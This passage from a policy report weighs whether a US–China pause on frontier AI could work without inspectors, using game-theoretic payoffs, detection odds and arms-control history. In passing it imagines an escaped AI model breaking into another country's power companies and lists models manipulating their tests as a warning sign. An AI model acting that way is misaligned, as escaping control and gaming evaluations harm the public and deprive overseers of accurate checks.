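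Such penalties reduce the amount of detection needed. If a cheat who is caught loses F on top of facing a return to racing, the required chance of timely detection is (T − C)/(T − R + F). A penalty of 5 that the cheat regarded as certain would reduce this requirement from 32% to 10%. If the cheat saw only a one-in-five chance that anyone would impose the penalty, the requirement would be 22%.

That doubt would be reasonable. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An American president would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in China. MIRI may be right that frightened leaders would use force, but the Chinese government also has to believe the threat, and it may not share their fear.

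Inspections also have a weakness, because the council can order one only by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so under the current draft China could block an inspection of its own site. Blocking it would look suspicious, but Gan's model requires proof.

Scher and colleagues also suggest penalties that would be easier to carry out. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently disable the chips, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. A government would be more willing to withhold approval than to launch missiles. But neither measure would affect undeclared chips, and a rival that refuses inspectors is unlikely to accept either one.

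### What Gan's model leaves out

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are both illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. It is also hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many inspectors or satellites it takes to produce 0.032 findings a month. The relationship between the window and the rate of findings is more dependable. If the window halves, the rate has to double.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Suppose monitoring has a 32% chance of exposing a real breach within the window, but also a 10% chance of a false alarm when the other side is honest. An adviser who thought there was a 20% chance of cheating should be only 44% sure of it after an alarm. Restarting on that evidence would more often than not destroy a deal the other side was keeping, and an air strike would be far worse. False alarms also make compliance less attractive, since an honest government may be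 punished. In this example, they raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 32% to 39%.

Governments could reduce the damage by responding in stages. When evidence is ambiguous, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips. But each stage takes time, and by Gan's figures a two-month delay would end the baseline deal at month 10.9.

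The model covers a single review period, in which a country that starts to cheat cannot stop. In practice, a country could start with a small project, suspend it when suspicions grew and resume later, which would make the cheating harder to detect. But governments expect to deal with each other again, and fear of losing many years of cooperation could deter a breach that looks worthwhile in a single period.

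Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. If each country counted this exposure as a loss of 0.5, a third of what it gains from the pause, it would pay for fewer findings, and the deal would end just before month 6. Satellites and spies also reveal secrets, but a government cannot prevent that by refusing to sign the agreement.

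## What a deal can achieve when nobody can check it

Governments that refuse inspectors can still exchange promises, and they sometimes keep promises nobody can check, usually because they already wanted to do what they promised. How much of an AI deal could rest on such motives depends on its terms.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In a televised speech on 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and to take others off ships. These were tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and no treaty limited them. Bush said the United States would go ahead whatever Moscow did, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced his own cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July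 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate. The new promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were made only in speeches, with no inspections or agreed count of the weapons.

| Tactical weapons | American promise | Soviet and Russian promises |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all nuclear mines, artillery shells and tactical missile warheads |
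| Naval | Remove all from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, and destroy many | Remove all from the same places and destroy a third |
| Air defence | None | Move to central storage and destroy half |
| Air-launched | None | Destroy half |

Both sides did much of what they had promised. In July 1992 Bush announced that the United States had brought home all its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads, which it later destroyed. By May 1992 Moscow had moved its tactical weapons out of the other former Soviet republics. Russia says it has cut its tactical stock by 75% and keeps the rest in central storage. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 13,000 to 22,000, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons a 75% cut represents.

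Each side had its own reasons for the cuts. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August 1991 and the republics were breaking away, so both presidents feared that small, portable weapons would end up with a rebel general or a new state. The American shells and missiles in Germany had such short ranges that they would have exploded in Germany or in countries that were no longer enemies. The US Navy had little use for its nuclear depth charges, which took up space and made some allies reluctant to admit its ships. Moscow was running out of money to guard and maintain thousands of ageing warheads.

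Ukraine did ask for proof that Russia would destroy the warheads it received. It halted shipments in March 1992, partly for this reason, and resumed them after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the destruction. A false promise could have hurt Ukraine more than the United States, because Ukraine was handing weapons to a stronger neighbour.

American complaints mostly concern weapons that the Russian army decided it still wanted. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate every nuclear warhead for the army's tactical missiles, but Russia kept some, and its newer Iskander missile can carry them. In 2003 the commander of the army's missile and artillery troops told the press that his troops still trained to use nuclear weapons. American officials complained publicly in 2004 and 2006. In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia was not keeping all its promises, though it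 had probably made the overall cut it claimed. Moscow says the pledges are not legally binding but are still relevant.

The U.S. government treats such promises as weaker than treaties. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) generally uses "violation" only for breaches of legal obligations and "adherence" for political commitments. The U.S. assessment of Russia is also less clear than the 2020 finding suggests. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department later found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. Without an agreed count, the assessment may depend on whether one looks at the total cut or at the weapons the army kept.

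American officials recently estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States has about 200. The imbalance worries NATO, but Bush had promised to withdraw the American weapons whatever Gorbachev did, and without Gorbachev's answer Russia might well have kept more. The promises worked for weapons that both governments were glad to give up, but not for those the Russian army found a use for again.

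### American and Chinese promises about AI

The United States and China have made two comparable promises about AI in weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made the narrower one in Lima on 16 November 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that an American security memo had barred AI from bypassing existing launch procedures a month earlier. China had resisted making a public declaration until the Lima meeting.

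The second promise, which is much vaguer, came out of the Shenzhen talks between Trump and Xi in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, reported that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

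| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | In China's account, AI stays under human control |
| Only said | Nothing important | Humans take part in all military decisions made with AI |
| Could outsiders check it? | No, because neither country would open its launch systems | No, and nobody has defined "involved" |
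| Reason to break it | Weak | Strong in a war where faster weapons win |

Neither promise can be verified, but the first, not to let software launch nuclear weapons, is more likely to last. A leader who broke it would give up control over the most important decision a government can make, and a fault could destroy the country. Leaders would be most tempted to break it by building a system that retaliates automatically if they are dead. Under the broader promise, commanders would have to accept slower drones and air defences while suspecting that the enemy has not.

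The Lima statement therefore probably changed little about what either country did. It may still have helped officials on both sides argue against later proposals for automation, and it gave each government some evidence of what the other feared.

### Why governments rarely accept enough checking

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why promises about more tempting weapons are hard to turn into treaties. A government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it often refuses because the inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy. A treaty is possible only if some level of openness reassures one side without endangering the other.

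Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Some deals work without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call these "closed" deals, and find that they succeed when spies and satellites are good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the condition in their model is

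[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In each round, secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The other side notices unfinished work with probability τ. G is how much better off a side is if it succeeds than if it is caught. S is the two sides' total savings from the deal, which is the most that one can offer the other for keeping it.

With invented values of λ = 10%, S = 8 and k = 1, a gain of 15 makes the right-hand side 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.8 even if τ is zero, so the deal holds without monitoring. If the gain rises to 30, the other side must have a 17% chance of noticing in each round, and if it rises to 60, a 58% chance. The first case needs no monitoring because the model assumes that the other side will discover any success and end the deal. That assumption is reasonable for a battleship, but a government might use a secret AI system for months without anyone recognising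 it, and deterring that would take more monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to the naval treaties. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or measure guns, and that any large excess tonnage would be "readily detected". The false weights of the Mogami and the Bismarck later showed that it was too confident about tonnage, but it was right that nobody could secretly build an extra battle fleet. Limits on aircraft and soldiers failed because factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Britain would not admit inspectors who might discover how few weapons it had in store.

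The ban on biological weapons fits the theory less well. Laboratories were easy to disguise and the Soviet Union was strongly tempted to cheat, so the theory predicts no deal without inspectors. The United States signed anyway because it had already given up the weapons and wanted little from Moscow in return.

The theory supports a moderate version of the claim that unverifiable AI deals are worthless, in which governments will rarely make deep deals and those they do make will be fragile. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, which have close civilian equivalents. An AI pause has elements of both, since a data centre is as easy to spot as a shipyard but the work inside it is harder to see.

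Their model also implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn whether a country was complying and nothing else. American and Soviet negotiators came close to that kind of inspection in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They gave up on inspections anywhere at any time, and the Americans devised a sensor for one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. A meter that reported how a data centre used its chips, but not what its models had learned, would have the same appeal.

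### Promises that enforce themselves

A sceptic can accept that governments keep unchecked promises and still think the promises accomplish little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested that governments comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore mean that the treaties were unambitious. The 1991 initiatives partly fit this description, as does the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which China made when its hacking was already declining.

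But what a government would do anyway can depend on what it expects the other side to do. A term is self-enforcing if keeping it is each side's best choice as long as the other keeps it too, even with no outside body to punish violations. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms are self-enforcing.

Since 1988, for example, Washington and Moscow have given each other at least 24 hours' notice before testing a long-range missile. A government that skipped the warning would gain a little secrecy but risk having the other side mistake its test for an attack. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it stopped the treaty's inspections but said it would keep sending these warnings.

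### What could survive in an AI deal

Warnings about AI accidents could work in much the same way. If an American model escaped and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Washington would want Beijing to know that this was an accident. One comment in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities among the real achievements of the May 2026 summit. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A strict pause might also make governments less honest in their warnings, because they would hesitate to report an accident in a project they had promised not to have.

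A promise might also convince each government that the other will comply, if both would rather stop than race. In the assurance game described earlier, with a 40% risk from a lone advance, each side should comply only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. A statement that raised China's estimate of American compliance from 60% to 70% would therefore change its best move from racing to complying. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such statements may carry no information. A government that meant to race would make the same promise as an honest one, because it too would want the other side to wait.

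People seem to be less suspicious than this. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues reported an experiment in which pairs of players in a similar game nearly always reached the better outcome if both could announce their plans first, and hardly ever did if neither could. The players risked only a few dollars, so the result may not apply to governments.

Laws that bind companies at home could be valuable even if the rival country ignored the deal. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A one-year pause with safety research lowers it to 27% if both countries pause and to 29% if only the leader does, so almost all the benefit comes from the leader's own restraint. This assumes that the first country to reach AI that surpasses human scientists somehow ends the danger from the other's project. If each project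 stays dangerous until it is finished, even a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. Some domestic rules make matters worse in the model because they slow the leader near the end, letting the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

Congress could pass such laws without a treaty, so the deal would help only by making them easier to pass. The effect might be large in Washington, where fear of China is the main argument against slowing down. It would be smaller if most members of Congress thought Beijing was lying.

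A promise could also slow Beijing by forcing its project into hiding, where it would have fewer chips. This needs no inspectors, but it does depend on spying and on Washington's willingness to respond to what it finds. If Beijing thought either was missing, it could use its known data centres without much fear.

Finally, governments could use a loose deal to prepare for a stricter one. They could agree on how to count chips, exchange lists of large data centres and test monitoring equipment on old hardware. These steps would be useful even if neither country paused in the meantime. Past arms control gives only moderate grounds for hope that a stricter deal would follow. Talks to limit American and Soviet long-range weapons failed in 1964 and first produced an agreement in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The biological weapons treaty, also signed in 1972, still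 has no inspectors.

### How an unchecked deal could do harm

An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington harms its own security to protect arms control agreements, and that it is reluctant to call out breaches and keeps respecting the "spirit" of a deal long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the 1987 missile treaty partly supports this. The United States first told Russia of its concerns about a banned missile in May 2013 but stayed in the treaty until August 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. It also had no substantive talks with Moscow about the broken parts of the 1991 initiatives after the mid-2000s. Ignorance was not the main problem in either case. American agencies knew where Russia had tested the missile, even though the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

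Besides encouraging false confidence, a failed promise can discredit later deals. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, with no inspectors and no signed agreement. At the end of August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November and must have spent months preparing them. The United States was much less ready and did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. President Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

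President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the start of 1960, and France, an American ally, began testing that February, so the moratorium's collapse was not a simple betrayal. Arms control continued despite the failure. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which other countries could detect from outside. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on the inspections needed to police them.

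### Matching the checking to the temptation

The negotiators of 1963 gave up the hardest part of the ban to check and kept the rest. An adviser can likewise go through an AI deal term by term and ask what each government would gain by secretly breaking each one. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance of timely detection needed to deter a breach is (T − C)/(T − R), or zero if a breach is worth no more than compliance.

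With C at 2.5 and R at 1.0, deterring a breach worth 2.2 requires no chance of detection, provided each side trusts the other to comply. Deterring a breach worth 2.55, like the slight excess over a cap in the earlier example, requires a 3% chance of detection. The baseline breakout, worth 3.2, requires 32%, and a breakout worth 6 would require 70%. The 3% figure is a little too low in practice, because the honest party is unlikely to restart a race over a trivial breach.

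| Term | Gain from a secret breach | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | Very small | Little |
| Each side warns of accidents that could look like attacks | Small, unless a warning would expose a banned project | Little |
| Developers test new models for dangerous behaviour | Some time saved | Some, mostly by each government at home |
| Both sides stay under a cap | Small for a slight excess, large for a breakout | Enough to find large projects |
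| Humans take part in all military decisions made with AI | Large in a fast-moving war | More than either army would allow |
| Both sides stop frontier development | Possibly very large | A great deal |

These ratings depend on what the two governments believe about the danger. If Chinese leaders thought Americans were exaggerating the risk of AI accidents, they would see even safety testing as a waste of time.

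Countries that share an interest in avoiding disaster may still need to check on each other. Wagman proposes that Washington and Beijing agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow down, since neither gains from losing control of AI. The signs include AI doing a growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual growth in chip use. Even if both governments sincerely wanted such an agreement, satellites could at best reveal some of the growth in chip use, and the country that saw the other signs first would probably be ahead and so have the most to lose by reporting them.

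## Putting the estimates together: a two-year pause worked through

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to stop developing frontier AI for 24 months. People can keep using existing models, and neither country admits inspectors. An American adviser has to compare signing and keeping this deal with refusing it, in which case the two countries race. The calculations below are this report's own, using the payoffs from Gan's model: C for a pause that both sides keep, R for an open race, and S for waiting while the other side advances.

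If China complies, the United States is better off by C − R than it would have been in a race. If China cheats and the United States finds out in time, it restarts and gets the race it would have had anyway. If China cheats and the United States finds out too late, or never, it is worse off by R − S. Let q be the chance that China complies, and D the chance of timely detection if it doesn't. Signing is better than refusing when

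q(C − R) > (1 − q)(1 − D)(R − S)

In Gan's baseline, C − R is 1.5 and R − S is 0.4. With no chance of detection, the two sides of the formula are equal when q is 0.4/(1.5 + 0.4), or 21%. The second column below uses a 32% chance of timely detection, which is just enough to deter cheating in Gan's baseline.

| How bad it is to be overtaken | Break-even q if D = 0 | Break-even q if D = 32% |
|---|---|---|
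| Gan's baseline (S = 0.6) | 21% | 15% |
| As bad as a catastrophe (S = −0.2) | 44% | 35% |
| A disaster (S = −5) | 80% | 73% |
| A disaster, but the secret project has an even chance of failing | 67% | 58% |

The last row assumes that a failed project leaves the United States no worse off than a race would, which halves the expected loss from cheating.

The value of S matters far more here than detection does. In Gan's formulas, a country that is pausing when a catastrophe destroys everything it values ends up with −0.2, which is just the loss from the pause. Someone who sets S to −5 is therefore assuming that life under Chinese dominance would be much worse than a catastrophe that nobody survived. Some people believe that, but many who would call being overtaken a disaster probably don't, and they should use a break-even closer to 44% than to 80%.

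### What the chance of compliance depends on

An adviser can't set q at whatever value is convenient. If China's leaders saw the payoffs as they are in Gan's baseline and expected no detection, they would always cheat, and q would fall below even the 21% break-even. The choice of q therefore mostly reflects the adviser's uncertainty about what kind of rival China is.

We can split q into two parts, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Chinese leaders would rather keep a pause than break it, provided the Americans keep it too, and a 75% chance that such leaders would trust Washington enough to comply. Together, these contribute 30 percentage points to q. In the other 60% of cases, the leaders would prefer to cheat, but suppose they comply one time in ten because they overestimate American spying. That adds 6 points, so q is 36%.

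Supporters of a pause sometimes argue for a higher figure because China is behind. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* says this gives China a stronger incentive to pause than the United States has. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's planners likewise says that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. But Dodge and Hochberg conclude from the same fact that China would sign in order to catch up by cheating. China's being behind is therefore a good reason to expect it to sign, but a much weaker reason to expect it to comply.

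A risky step by China before signing, of the kind Kydd analysed, would be better evidence. But China risks hardly anything at the start of a deal with no inspectors, so the adviser learns little from its agreement.

Detection improves the result both by limiting the damage from cheating and by making cheating less attractive. If Washington could convince half the leaders who prefer to cheat that they would probably be caught, q in the example would rise from 36% to 60%. That would help the United States even if its real chance of catching them stayed the same.

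The adviser should also estimate D, and the project's chance of failing, for the kind of covert project China would choose rather than for an average one. Governments with nowhere good to hide a project are more likely to comply, so those that cheat will tend to have better hiding places and a better chance of success.

### Signing and cheating are separate decisions

The rule assumes that the United States will keep its word, and compares that with having no deal. A government that has already signed must instead choose between complying and cheating, and it needs more confidence that its rival will comply before complying is the better choice.

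This example uses the assurance game described earlier, with C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.4 and a payoff of 2.2 for an unanswered breakout. With no detection, signing and complying is better than a race if q is above 29%, but it is better than cheating only if q is above 67%. At q = 50%, complying is worth 1.45, cheating 1.6 and refusing the deal 1.0.

An adviser who requires 67% before signing will therefore turn down some deals that would leave an honest United States better off. However, a government that signs at 50% will be tempted to cheat, and Beijing can work that out. American courts and a free press make it more believable that Washington will resist the temptation.

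### Three sets of inputs

| | Hawk | Middle | Pause supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides pause (C) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Open race (R) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Waiting while China advances (S) | −5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of timely detection (D) | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that the secret project fails | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that China complies (q) | 5% | 36% | 50% |
| Break-even q | 80% | 25% | None: signing wins at any q |
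| Verdict | Refuse | Sign | Sign |
| Single change that reverses it | q above 80% | Chance of failure below 14%, or q below 25% | S below −3 |

The hawk's q and D come from Dodge and Hochberg. They put the likelihood that any treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero", which the table rounds up to 5%. They call verification almost impossible, so D is zero, although that slightly understates what spies could detect. C and R are Gan's baseline values. Dodge and Hochberg don't use payoffs, so the −5 is this report's stand-in for their fear of Chinese dominance.

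Almost nothing except a different view of China would change the hawk's verdict. If q stays at 5%, the chance of timely detection would have to reach almost 99%. Even with Gan's much milder S of 0.6, the break-even q is 21%. Arguments about satellites and hidden data centres will therefore not persuade the hawk unless they show that Beijing would comply because it expected to be caught. The opponent in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* seems to assume that q is zero, but never argues for it.

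The middle column again uses Gan's values for C and R. S is set on the assumption that being overtaken is no better than a catastrophe, and q is the 36% from the invented example. D is the 18% chance of detection within 12 months estimated earlier from the Soviet biological weapons case.

The 50% chance of failure is the weakest number in this column. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* quotes the project's estimate of how much computing power China could divert under Plan A without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project put an 80% chance on the amount being between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's roughly 20 million frontier chips. By the rough square-root estimate used earlier, a project with 20,000 chips would take about three and a half years to catch up with a paused United States,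 and one with 280,000 would take about 11 months. Catching up within the 24-month pause would take about 60,000 chips.

An even chance of failure seems reasonable given that range, but the range assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. With no inspectors, China could also use its known data centres, so a project that Beijing really wanted would probably catch up in time. If failure were impossible, the break-even would rise to 40% and the middle adviser should refuse. But catching up doesn't by itself give China anything it can use, and the AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

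The supporter's column uses the risks in Gan's background scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a two-year mutual pause with safety research lowers that to 7%. The payoff formulas then give an R of −0.2 and a C of 2.6. S is zero even if a lone Chinese project is as dangerous as a race. With these values, waiting is better than racing, so the United States should sign, regardless of what it thinks of China. Waiting is still better without Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, in which case the two risks are 99% and 79%.

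If waiting beats racing, the United States should stop even without a deal, and a treaty that China was certain to break would add nothing. Yet almost no prominent supporter of a pause wants the United States to stop alone, presumably because they think being overtaken would be worse than the zero in the table. If being overtaken is scored at −3, the supporter's verdict holds only if q is above 50%. At −5, q must be above 63%.

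The supporter's column has a zero for detection because this pause has no inspections. The best-known supporters propose deals that include them, so their estimates of detection don't apply here. For example, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a secret operation spread over many sites would be highly unlikely to escape notice under MIRI's own monitoring scheme.

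The record of inspected nuclear treaties is no better a source for D. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the systems that monitored the main American–Russian missile treaties. An earlier system, which focused on nuclear sites that governments declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A deal without inspectors would have fewer ways to detect violations than either system had.

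### Errors that change the answer

People on both sides count the same point more than once. A hawk might lower C from 2.5 to 1.5 because China could cheat, although q already covers that possibility. In Gan's baseline with no detection, this raises the break-even from 21% to 44%. A supporter might use one fact, that secrecy slows a covert project, to raise D to 44%, raise the chance of failure to 50% and improve S from −5 to −2. Together these changes cut the break-even from 80% to 36%. Slowness can legitimately affect more than one input, but the adviser should be able to explain each change separately.

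The alternative to the deal is a race, which in Gan's baseline carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and which China might win. Comparing the deal instead with a safe world in which the United States keeps its lead sets a test that no deal can pass. Suppose a hawk who sets S at −5 accepts a one-in-five chance of the same outcome in an open race. R then falls from 1.0 to −0.2. If a pause that both sides kept would remove that danger, the break-even falls from 80% to 64%. If the danger would return when the pause ended, C falls too and the break-even stays at 80%. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they treat a kept pause as permanent safety, since both countries can start racing again in month 25.

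The length of the deal affects nearly every input. If it takes five years on average to find a breach, the chance of finding one within 24 months is 33%. But if China needs only 12 months to catch up, discovery in month 20 is too late, so the formula should use the chance of finding a breach within 12 months, which is 18%. If China needs only seven months, as Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implies, the chance falls to 11%.

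In Gan's simulation, the first year of the pause provides almost three quarters of the reduction in risk. It is also less dangerous than the second, because Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A rival that cheated from the first day of a one-year pause would only just draw level as the Americans restarted. If China were faster than Gan's follower, the safe period would be shorter. An adviser who cannot get China to accept inspectors in a two-year deal could propose a one-year deal, and make any extension depend on China accepting them.
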